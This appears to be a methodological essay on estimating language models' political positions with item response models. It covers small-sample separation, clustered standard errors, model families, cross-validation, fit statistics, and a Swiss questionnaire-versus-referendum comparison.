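Suppose six models have positions −1.5, −0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5, and the three on the left answer no to an item while the three on the right answer yes. With b = 0, the probability of these six answers is 0.11 for a = 1, 0.28 for a = 2, 0.65 for a = 5 and 0.995 for a = 20. The probability keeps rising with a, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the item's discrimination is infinite. Statisticians call this separation. Similarly, if a is positive for every item, a respondent who answers yes to everything has an infinite estimated position.

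Separation is common in very small samples. If an item's true discrimination is 1.5, these six models will split perfectly or answer unanimously about 51% of the time, so around 53 of 105 such items would have no finite estimate.

Software usually returns a number anyway, because it stops after a fixed number of steps or because a prior holds the estimate down. With a prior, the estimate then depends heavily on the prior's width. Under a normal prior centred on zero, the discrimination of the perfectly split item is 4.3 if the standard deviation is 5, the value Clinton and colleagues use for their item parameters, and 1.2 if it is 1. The item therefore provides about 14 times as much information at its own location under the wider prior, although the six answers are the same.

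Separated items also reinforce whatever ordering of the models the procedure has found. They get the largest weights because they agree with that ordering, and those weights then make the ordering look secure, even though some items will agree with it by chance. If six models answered 105 items by coin flip, any given ordering of the models would perfectly explain about 16 of the items, not counting the unanimous ones.

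Even a large sample doesn't remove the need for a prior or something like it. Takayama and Shimizu analysed answers to knowledge questions by more than 6,500 model entries and still added a weak ridge penalty, which works like a normal prior, for items whose answers gave little information. In high school mathematics, they ended up with a discrimination of zero for 121 of 270 items.

### 630 responses or six respondents

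The 105 runs that Wachter and colleagues made with each model give 630 responses per item, but their rule of thumb for sample size assumes independent respondents. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a study of cultural values in twenty models, set out the standard correction for clustered samples, Kish's design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of runs per model and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same model. If ρ is 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 104 × 0.9 = 94.6. Dividing 630 by 94.6 leaves 6.7, or about seven effective respondents. One run of each model would have given six, so the other 624 runs add less than one. An analysis that counts all 630 as independent reports standard errors nearly ten times too small. (The formula is exact for an average answer and only a guide for a discrimination.)

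Repeated runs add little because a model can depart from the 2PL curve in the same way every time. It may react to a word in the statement, or to a topic that its developer paid special attention to, in a way its position doesn't predict. If every model followed the 2PL exactly, 105 runs would reveal each model's probability of agreeing with an item, and two such probabilities at known positions would fix a and b. In practice, the runs measure the six models' probabilities very precisely, but those probabilities still scatter around the curve.

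The value of 0.9 for ρ is an assumption, but not an extreme one. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), two answers from the model Qwen3-8B to the same question correlated at 0.96 to 0.97, so the pair counted as about 1.02 independent answers. A pair from a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters counted as 1.07. Those questions weren't political, and free-text answers like those Wachter and colleagues collected may vary more. If ρ were only 0.5, the 630 runs would count as about 12 respondents.

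A researcher can also let the data determine the correction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of answers in the same cluster:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (naive) + (1/n²) × sum over pairs of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the total number of answers, sᵢ and sⱼ are two scores from one cluster, and s̄ is the overall mean. The sum counts each pair in both orders. If all answers within a cluster are identical, the cluster counts as a single observation. In simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), the clustered error averaged 1.4, 1.6 or 2.1 times the naive one, depending on how closely the answers in a cluster were related.

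The correction can change conclusions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) analysed answers to 116 survey questions from language models given up to 2,700 invented biographies. When the researchers clustered the errors by question and by biography, the large effects of ideology remained, but several small effects of race and age did not. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, used the same 350 prompts repeatedly. It acknowledges that its 8,830 responses are therefore equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and that its intervals should be about 2.3 times as wide.

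However, clustered standard errors are reliable only with many clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite a usual minimum of about 50, and note that with 11 to 20 models, a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. With six models, the clustered error is itself a very rough estimate.

### What more runs can answer

Repeated runs are the right data for questions about a single model, such as how often it gives each answer to a prompt, how often it refuses, and whether rewording the prompt shifts those rates. *Political Plasticity*, for example, estimated the probability of a "yes" from ten runs for models that don't reveal their probabilities. A proportion based on ten runs has a standard error of up to 0.16, and 100 runs would have reduced that to at most 0.05. The study also ran these models with temperature, the setting that controls randomness,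 at its maximum. A temperature of 2 turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.75, so the ten runs may measure something different from the probabilities the study read directly from other models.

At a temperature of zero, a model that gives "support" a probability of 0.55 says "support" nearly every time. The median kappa above 0.95 that Aldahoul and colleagues found across repetitions therefore shows that the answers are repeatable, but it doesn't show how many of them were close calls.

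Additional repeats improve comparisons between models only slightly. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the repeats from one to 20 raised the generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in scores that reflects stable differences, from 0.347 to 0.365. By the same calculation, unlimited repeats would raise it only to about 0.366.

| More of these | Make this more precise | But barely affect |
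|---|---|---|
| Runs | How often one model gives each answer under one prompt | Item parameters |
| Items | Each model's position | The parameters of any one item |
| Models | Item parameters, and claims about models in general | The position of any one model |
| Prompts | A model's average position across wordings | Item parameters |

The sample size therefore depends on what is being estimated. A study with six models, 105 items and one prompt has a sample of 105 items for locating a model, six models for calibrating an item, and one prompt for estimating the prompt's effect.

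### Models that are related to each other

There can also be less evidence than the number of models suggests, because some models are related. Developers release several sizes and versions of a model, other groups fine-tune them, and some developers train a small model on the output of a larger "teacher". If Wachter and colleagues left out the models built on one of their two base models to check whether the item parameters change, only three models would remain.

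Suppose 40 models come from ten families of four, and their departures from the item curves correlate at 0.8 within a family. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, so the 40 models count as about 12 independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as 16. Nobody knows the actual correlation for political items. It could be low for some families, since Plisiecki and colleagues found models from the same developer at opposite ends of their main component.

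Takayama and Shimizu found signs that models from the same family resemble each other. On questions about government and politics, they plotted each model's estimated ability against the average probability it gave to the correct answer. The points formed several bands, and models derived from Mistral dominated the upper one. When they weighted the items by discrimination, the bands nearly merged. They warn that this follows from how the 2PL estimates ability and isn't evidence that the family differences have gone. They also point out that treating each model as a cluster does not account for dependence between models.

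Treating each family as a cluster is better than treating models as independent, but it leaves fewer clusters and requires knowing the families. Public records may show who fine-tuned which open model, but a developer may not disclose which teacher model it used. A tendency shared by all language models is even harder to detect, because no model in the sample lacks it. If every model tends to reject statements containing the word "cut", the estimated location of an item with that word shifts. The models can still be compared with each other, but not with people.

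### What each remedy assumes

Calibrating the items on people avoids this problem. With 60,000 survey participants, the errors in a and b are negligible, so a language model's standard error depends only on its own answers. A study could then place a single model as precisely as it could place each of 40. But this assumes measurement invariance, meaning that the items work the same way for models as for people. If they do not, the model's estimated position will be wrong even though its standard error is small, and adding participants will not correct it.

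A researcher can also calibrate items on earlier language models and keep them fixed for new ones. Takayama and Shimizu call the resulting standard errors "fixed-item" and note that they leave out the uncertainty in the items. This omission is harmless when the items were calibrated on 60,000 people but serious when they were calibrated on 40 models. Errors in the item locations shift the estimated positions of all the new models in roughly the same direction, so the distances between models are more reliable than their distances from zero.

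With a hierarchical prior, the estimate of each item's discrimination draws on the other items. The researcher treats the discriminations as draws from one distribution and estimates its centre and spread from all 105 items, instead of fixing the prior's standard deviation at 1 or 5. An item that splits six models perfectly then gets a high but finite value. This assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes some from others. A vague statement of principle and a concrete tax proposal may not be exchangeable, and the prior will pull an exceptional item towards the average. Estimating the spread can also fail without warning. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* reports that a model with random effects, fitted to weakly clustered yes/no data, can estimate both of its variance terms as zero and so show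 no clustering.

Using the probability behind each answer also gets more information from it. In Takayama and Shimizu's fractional-response model, if a language model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, its answer counts as 0.7 of a yes and 0.3 of a no. The rest of the 2PL is unchanged. Suppose the six language models that split perfectly gave "yes" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Their most likely answers would still split perfectly, but the probabilities give a finite discrimination of about 1.5.

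In simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with single answers improved the item parameter estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with single answers. The size of that gain depends on how little noise the researchers gave the simulated probabilities, which didn't come from real systems. Adding models with single answers to a sample of models with probabilities initially made the item estimates worse, because the method weights both kinds of data equally.

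This assumes that a probability and a single answer measure the same tendency. When Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models for which they had both, the single answers tended to give higher abilities, largely because choosing the most likely option turns a probability of 0.6 into a definite answer. The effect on a political scale could be large. If a model gives the left-wing answer a probability of 0.6 on each of 20 items with a = 1 and b = 0, its probabilities place it at ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. At zero temperature, the same model gives 20 left-wing answers and has no finite position. Many commercial models don't provide probabilities, and for those that reason before answering, no simple probability is available. Using probabilities also doesn't increase the number of models being scaled.

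Resampling, or bootstrapping, can show how imprecise the estimated positions are, though it doesn't make them more precise. The researcher draws items, prompts or models at random with replacement, repeats the whole analysis on each resample, and records how much the positions move. Resampling models is informative when there are 40 but crude when there are six, because a resample of six contains only about four different models on average. If the researcher resamples whole model families and there are only two, half of the resamples contain just one family.

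| Remedy | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Calibrating items on people | Items work the same way for people and language models |
| Hierarchical priors | No item is known in advance to differ from the rest |
| Answer probabilities | A probability measures the same tendency as an answer |
| Resampling | The resampled units are independent draws from the population of interest |

### Standard errors for ideal points

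The best recent evidence on whether such standard errors can be trusted comes from simulations of legislative voting. Seo and colleagues simulated 1,000 response matrices, each with 400 legislators and 1,000 bills. For every legislator, their 95% intervals contained the true position in close to 95% of simulations. An older approximation estimated the positions just as well, but its intervals missed the true position too often for the vast majority of legislators. The approximation replaces the likelihood with a simpler function that peaks in nearly the same place but has a different curvature there, and the standard error depends on that curvature.

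Bayesian sampling gave larger standard errors than Seo and colleagues' method, especially near the centre. They attribute the difference to the priors, which add uncertainty that their method leaves out, and they advise against comparing the two directly. In a simulation based on the 112th Congress, standard errors also grew as positions moved further from zero and as the share of missing votes rose. Language models that answer almost everything one way, or refuse often, should therefore have the widest intervals.

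This does not establish that the method works for six or 40 respondents. Seo and colleagues had about 400 votes on every bill, and they note that nobody has proved that the error estimates are correct even in large samples. A researcher with few models can run the same test at the size of their own study. The simulated answers should come from plausible item parameters, such as discriminations around 1.5, not from the fitted ones. If the fitted discriminations are very large, every simulated matrix will be almost identical to the original, and the positions will look far more certain than they are.

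### Comparing two models and ranking forty

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap, which is too strict a test. Suppose A is at 0 and B at 0.6, each with a standard error of 0.2. Their 95% intervals run from −0.39 to 0.39 and from 0.21 to 0.99, so they overlap. But the relevant quantity is the difference, whose standard error is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × covariance)

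If the errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 0.28, and the interval for the difference runs from 0.05 to 1.15, which excludes zero. If A and B answered the same items, their errors probably have a positive covariance, because a misjudged item location moves both positions in the same direction. That would make the standard error of the difference smaller than 0.28.

The effect of shared items is easy to see in simple counts. Suppose two models answer the same 46 questions, and A gives 8 right-wing answers and B gives 16. The intervals for their shares run from 6% to 28% and from 21% to 49%, and a test that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated gives p = 0.053. Now suppose they answered 36 questions identically, and B took the right-wing side on nine of the other ten. If the two were equally right-wing, a split that uneven would occur only 2.1% of the time. (The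 calculation still assumes that the ten questions are independent of each other.)

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, counted its 2,400 answers to 120 prompts as only 407 independent answers when comparing groups of prompts. The same correction would have gone in the wrong direction for comparing models, since every model had answered every prompt. For that comparison, the study shuffled the results within each prompt 20,000 times and checked how often chance produced a difference between models as large as the observed one.

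Ranks are usually less certain than a table of positions suggests. Suppose 41 models have true positions with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3. A model in the middle could plausibly rank anywhere from about 6th to 36th, while one two standard deviations to the left would rank between 1st and about 9th. Researchers can find such a range for each model by ranking the models in every posterior draw, as Clinton and colleagues did with senators, or in every resample. The draws also give the probability that one named model is to the right of another, which is about 98% in the example of A and B.

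Testing every pair of models calls for a stricter significance threshold. Forty-one models form 820 pairs, and if all the models had the same position, about 41 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level.

### What the standard error leaves out

All of these standard errors hold the prompt and the role fixed, so they describe only how much a position might change with different items or, in some methods, different models. They don't include the change from using a different prompt or role, which can be large. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Llama 3.1 70B answered the Political Compass as 200,000 invented people, and its positions covered 49% of the compass, compared with 35% for the 8B version and about 26% for Mistral 7B. Rewording a question would cause a much smaller spread, because these prompts asked the models to be different people.

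Prompt sensitivity should be estimated separately. Suppose a model's position has a standard error of 0.2 from the items, and its true position varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 across reasonable wordings of the prompt. The standard error is 0.2 for a claim about one exact prompt, but √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36 for a claim about how the model would answer under another wording. Doubling the number of items lowers the 0.36 only to 0.33. If the model's typical position is estimated by averaging over five wordings, the standard error is √(0.2² + 0.3²/5) = 0.24.

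Models' rankings may be more stable than their positions. Didenko and colleagues varied the role, topic, language and temperature, and found that the models kept their relative order even when scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the order changed between legislators, justices and voters, but the items and methods also differed between these comparisons. Summary figures can make rankings look more stable than they are. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Trhlik and colleagues that ranked nine models on emotions and personality traits in five settings and found an average Kendall's W of 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings. That corresponds to an average rank correlation of a little under 0.6 between pairs of settings.

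Wordings can reasonably count as a sample of the many ways to ask the same question, so it makes sense to average a model's positions over them. Roles can't be treated this way, because the average of a model's positions as a voter, a justice and a member of the House doesn't describe its position in any of those roles.

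## Whether a position predicts answers to new questions

A position can have a small standard error and still be useless for predicting anything beyond the answers used to estimate it. Fitting the statistical model means finding positions and item parameters that reproduce the answers in the response matrix, so some agreement with those answers is guaranteed.

Suppose six language models answer 105 items by flipping a coin, and a researcher lines the models up in any order. For each item, the researcher then picks the direction and cutting point that classify the most answers correctly. On average, this classifies 82% of the answers correctly. Guessing the more common answer to each item gets 66% right, so the scale seems to remove almost half of the errors. On new flips, both methods would be right half the time.

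Similar figures are more informative for Congress. According to *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data* (2011), roll-call scaling correctly classifies over 80% of US votes. If 435 legislators voted by flipping coins, choosing the best-fitting cutting point for each roll call would correctly classify only a little over half of their votes.

Comparing positions with another measure doesn't validate them if both come from the same answers. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) notes that legislators with extreme ideal points vote with their party more often, but that this may partly reflect how researchers estimate ideal points from roll calls. Likewise, a study can't validate language models' positions by showing that the leftmost models agree most with Democrats on the bills used to estimate those positions.

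### Predicting held-out answers

Cross-validation avoids this circularity. The researcher hides some of the answers, fits the model to the rest and predicts the hidden ones. Gerrish and Blei did this with congressional votes, hiding one sixth at a time. The one-dimensional model gave hidden votes an average log-probability between −0.209 and −0.077, depending on the chamber and Congress. This is a typical probability of 81% to 93% for the vote the legislator cast.

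Such figures need a baseline, because lopsided answers are easy to predict. The usual baseline predicts that each respondent will give the majority answer among the other respondents to each item. In the survey that Aldahoul and colleagues used, about 82% of the language models' answers were liberal, so guessing "liberal" every time would be right about 82% of the time without using any positions. A scale that got 84% right would remove only a ninth of the errors left by that guess. Similarly, Grok matched the popular result on 60% of the Swiss referendums while voting No on nearly all of them.

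If held-out predictions are no better than the majority baseline, the positions add no predictive value. Researchers should compare log-probabilities as well as the share of correct predictions, because the share treats a 51% prediction the same as a 99% one. They should also hold out whole topics and model families, because a near-duplicate question or a closely related model in the fitting data can reveal the held-out answer.

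*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) reports a test of this kind on nine language models, though not with political items. The items tested four behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests and following constraints, and each model tried each item 40 times. The researchers hid a tenth of the model–item combinations and fitted several item response models to the rest. The table gives the results for 183 items on following constraints. Its third column is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters, and its last is the negative log-likelihood. Lower is better for both.

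| Statistical model | Free parameters | Visible answers (BIC) | Held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal discriminations | 191 | 52,196 | 3,537 |
| 2PL | 374 | 50,260 | 3,979 |
| Two dimensions | 565 | 45,384 | 5,331 |
| Three dimensions | 756 | 42,933 | 12,685 |

Each added set of parameters improved the fit to the visible answers but worsened the predictions of the hidden ones. Many discrimination estimates hit the limits the researchers had set, as we would expect with so few respondents. Stronger priors might have helped. The study also used only one random selection of hidden answers.

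The first two rows are also evidence on whether a 2PL improves on a plain count, because the model with equal discriminations places respondents who answer the same items by their count alone. That model predicted held-out answers better than the 2PL in all four categories. A researcher with a few dozen language models should therefore try predicting held-out answers from the count first. If the 2PL position predicts them no better, the discriminations aren't worth estimating, although a model with equal discriminations is still useful for comparing respondents who answered different items.

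### Comparing simulated answers with real ones

Another test is to simulate many response matrices from the fitted model and check whether the real one resembles them. The result depends on which feature the researcher compares. *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (2026) simulated votes in the 17th Korean National Assembly. The simulated 95% intervals contained the real approval rates for 96.4% of bills and 95.7% of legislators. But the statistical model has a separate term for each bill's popularity and for each legislator's readiness to vote yes, so it was almost certain to match these rates.

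Predicting how often two respondents agree is a harder test. Suppose two language models both have position 0 and answer 20 items, each with a = 1 and b = 0. The 2PL predicts that they will agree on about 10 items. If they agree on 18 or more, which has a probability of 0.0002 under the 2PL, they share something that their positions don't capture, such as a second dimension or a common developer. Many such pairs would count against the scale.

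The 2PL also implies that ranking the models by their chance of giving the keyed answer produces the same order on every item keyed in the same direction. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) argues that models also differ in which items favour them. It adds a distance between each model and each item, and a shorter distance raises the chance of a correct answer.

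Repeated runs make this kind of misfit easier to see. If the fitted probability is 0.5 and the true one is 0.8, one answer gives almost no evidence of the gap, but 40 runs show it clearly. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* also refitted its simplest model nine times, leaving out one language model each time. The item locations typically moved by 0.08 to 0.12 units, compared with about 0.03 in simulated data, so the real answers departed from the statistical model. Despite this clear misfit, the items kept nearly the same order, and no omitted model's position moved by more than 0.082.

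### Respondents and items that don't fit

A scale can work for most respondents and fail for a few. Person-fit statistics look for these. The best known, l_z, compares the log-probability of a respondent's answers, l, with its expected value at the estimated position:

l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

On the three-item test, the answer patterns yes-yes-no and no-yes-yes both gave a position of 0.62, but their l_z values were 0.80 and −2.81, respectively. A large negative value means that the answers are much less probable than expected for that position.

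Researchers have often treated l_z values below −1.96 as significant, assuming that l_z follows a standard normal distribution. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) cites Snijders' proof that it doesn't when the position is estimated. Simulating answers from the fitted model gives a better threshold. The statistic is also undefined for the language model that gave ten right-wing economic answers and ten left-wing social ones, because every pattern of answers was equally probable at its position.

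Some kinds of model may fit a scale worse than others. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) computed a person-fit statistic for language models on medical questions and found unusual answer patterns mostly among the weaker models. Researchers using a political scale should check whether the models that fit poorly cluster at one end or near the centre.

Bafumi and colleagues allow for surprises by giving every vote a small chance of going the "wrong" way. With an error rate of 5% in each direction, predicted probabilities stay between 5% and 95%, so one odd vote can't dominate an estimate. They limit each rate to 10% and say they wouldn't want to use even an approximate logistic model if the rates were much higher.

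Item fit applies the same idea to the columns of the response matrix. Infit is an item's average squared residual divided by the value predicted by the item response model, with more weight on informative answers, so it is about 1 when the model fits. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, calibrated 14 questions about digital skills on 6,245 South Korean adults. They then had GPT-OSS 120B answer as 1,300 invented people with matching demographics. On the human scale, 12 of the 14 items had infit below 0.70, so the answers were more regular than the calibration predicted. The invented people almost never chose the lowest answer. Among respondents aged 60 or over with at most primary education, 86.3% of the real people chose it for every computer question, and none of the invented people did.

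Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of internal consistency, was about 0.94 for the generated answers, which looks excellent. Infit well above 1 would count against a joint scale because it suggests noise or another dimension. So would infit well below 1, which suggests that the human item parameters don't describe how language models answer.

### From a Swiss questionnaire to Swiss referendums

Each of these tests uses only one questionnaire. Barmettler asked whether positions on one questionnaire predict answers to another. The first was Smartvote, with 67 usable questions and four answer options. Barmettler ran a principal components analysis on the answers of the 184 Swiss politicians, then placed 66 language models from 27 families on the resulting map. The first component ordered the six parties from left to right almost exactly as expected.

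All 66 models landed in a narrow region left of the centre of parliament (p = 0.0002). Their distance from the centre on the first component was 3.6 times the standard deviation among the models. Country of origin, release date and whether the weights were open made no detectable difference.

Barmettler then presented nine flagship models with 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, in four languages and at three levels of detail. The main comparison uses the short German summaries and excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro because of its refusals, leaving eight models.

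| | Smartvote | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | Four | Two |
| Arguments for and against in the prompt | Yes | No |
| Comparison | Politicians' answers | Parties' voting recommendations |
| Average correlation between agreement and a party's place from left to right | −0.77 | 0.34 |
| Social Democrats (SP) or centrist Die Mitte | SP by 4 points | Die Mitte by 22 points |

The correlation rose for all eight models, which gives p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with eight pairs. However, the models all voted on the same 48 proposals. A different set of proposals could have shifted all eight correlations together, and the p-value doesn't account for this.

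Barmettler tested prediction directly by comparing each model's Smartvote position with how much more the model agreed with the SP than with the right-wing SVP on the referendums. The rank correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.55). With eight models, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 0.6, and only a correlation of at least 0.74 in either direction would have been significant.

Some models' answers depended heavily on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the referendums, but Mistral Large did so on only 50%. That is still far above chance, since four coin flips all agree 12.5% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick voted Yes on 54% of the proposals in French and 94% in Italian, so a position estimated from its votes in one of these languages would predict its votes in the other poorly.

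A question left out of the fit may also have appeared in the language model's training data. GPT-5.4 matched the popular result on 97.9% of the referendums, possibly because its training data included the results. Barmettler found no significant drop for votes held after a model's release, but few such votes were available. Memorized results wouldn't explain the shift between parties, because a referendum's result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with.

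### Two traits, a poor measurement or a new format

Barmettler favours the explanation that the models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when they face concrete trade-offs. Left-wing parties recommended change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals of every kind moves towards the centre parties without becoming more right-wing. If this is right, the two instruments measure different traits. The No votes of Grok and Mistral fit this explanation well.

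Smartvote questions and referendums don't differ consistently in how concrete they are. One Smartvote question proposes a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and its prompt included arguments on both sides, while the main referendum prompt had only a summary. Adding more detail to the referendum prompt changed few votes, and the models were 81% to 96% consistent across its three versions.

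The second reading is that both instruments measure one trait, but too poorly to show the connection. The models' Smartvote positions are close together, which weakens any correlation. If questionnaire positions and referendum votes correlate at 0.8 among politicians, and the same relationship holds for models spread 0.3 times as widely, the models' correlation would be only 0.37. Comparing the models' order on two halves of the referendums would show whether there is anything stable to predict. If the two orders don't match, no questionnaire could predict them.

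The third is the change from four options to two. This can reverse the direction of agreement, although Barmettler argues that it can only lower agreement. Suppose a model and a left-wing party both answer "yes" to two questions, and a centre party answers "no". On three others, the model and the centre party answer "rather no", and the left-wing party answers "rather yes". Barmettler's Smartvote formula gives 85% agreement with the left-wing party and 60% with the centre party. Reducing the same answers to yes and no gives 40% and 60%. Recoding the real Smartvote answers in this way would show how much of the shift comes from the format.

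There is good evidence that these models sided with centrist parties on these referendums. The evidence that their questionnaire and referendum positions are unrelated is weak, and it doesn't favour two separate traits over poor measurement as the explanation. There is still no evidence that a model's questionnaire position predicts its referendum votes.

Most of this also applies to item response models. The agreement rates are calculated without a scaling method, so the shift towards the centre would be the same under a 2PL model. The correlation of −0.25 is less certain to hold, because the language models are so close together that different item weights could reorder them.

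An item response model would allow a more precise test because it gives a probability for each vote. A researcher could estimate the parameters a and b for each referendum from politicians' votes on the same proposals, then predict each language model's vote from its Smartvote position. Predictions no better than the majority baseline would be direct evidence against the scale.

### Self-reports and behaviour

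Contreras tested whether what models report about themselves predicts what they do. Answers from 25 models to statements about their own behaviour had produced five factors, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras then wrote 20 ordinary user requests that invited the behaviours without requiring them, and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

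| Factor | Self-report and human ratings (95% interval) | Human and language-model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.18) | 0.51 |

The correlations could have reached 0.55 to 0.78 despite the noise in the human ratings, so that noise doesn't explain the low average. Guardedness shows the mismatch between self-reports and human ratings most clearly, because people rated it most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reports placed it slightly below average in guardedness, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above. Verbosity may be an exception, but self-reported verbosity barely predicted the number of words in a reply (r = 0.12).

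Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings and at 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04, without correction for multiple tests), but it is a reason not to validate a scale using only other language models.

The intervals for single factors are wide, and 20 requests may not bring out every behaviour. The self-reports were scale ratings while the behaviour was free text, so the difference in format may explain part of the gap. Still, the study is good evidence that a questionnaire can pass every internal check and predict behaviour poorly. The study's factors aren't political, so it doesn't show that political scales fail in the same way.

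### Claiming less

A defender of these scales can reply that they were never meant to predict everything. A scale may describe answers to one kind of question well even if it reveals little about answers to other kinds. Aldahoul and colleagues take a similar view when they call their models' positions role-conditioned.

The reply is reasonable, and a researcher who accepts it can still make several useful claims. These include that one model gives more left-wing answers than another to survey questions of this kind, that a new version has a different position from the last one, or that fine-tuning changed the answers. Such claims still have to hold on new, held-out questions of the same kind.

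Someone who accepts the reply can't use the same position as evidence of how a model would vote on bills, write an essay or advise a user. Models can also answer differently when they write freely, which is one reason *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) studies open-ended requests.

Whether a model influences its users also has to be tested separately. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, voters who discussed an issue with a language model moved 3.5 percentage points towards its measured position on average, but the effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Without that instruction, they found no effect, and their interval excluded the smallest effect they had preregistered as meaningful.

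Supporting a broader claim requires measuring the same models in both settings, and using more models than most studies do. Contreras estimates that detecting a true correlation of 0.40 with 80% power would take about 50 models, and more if some are related.
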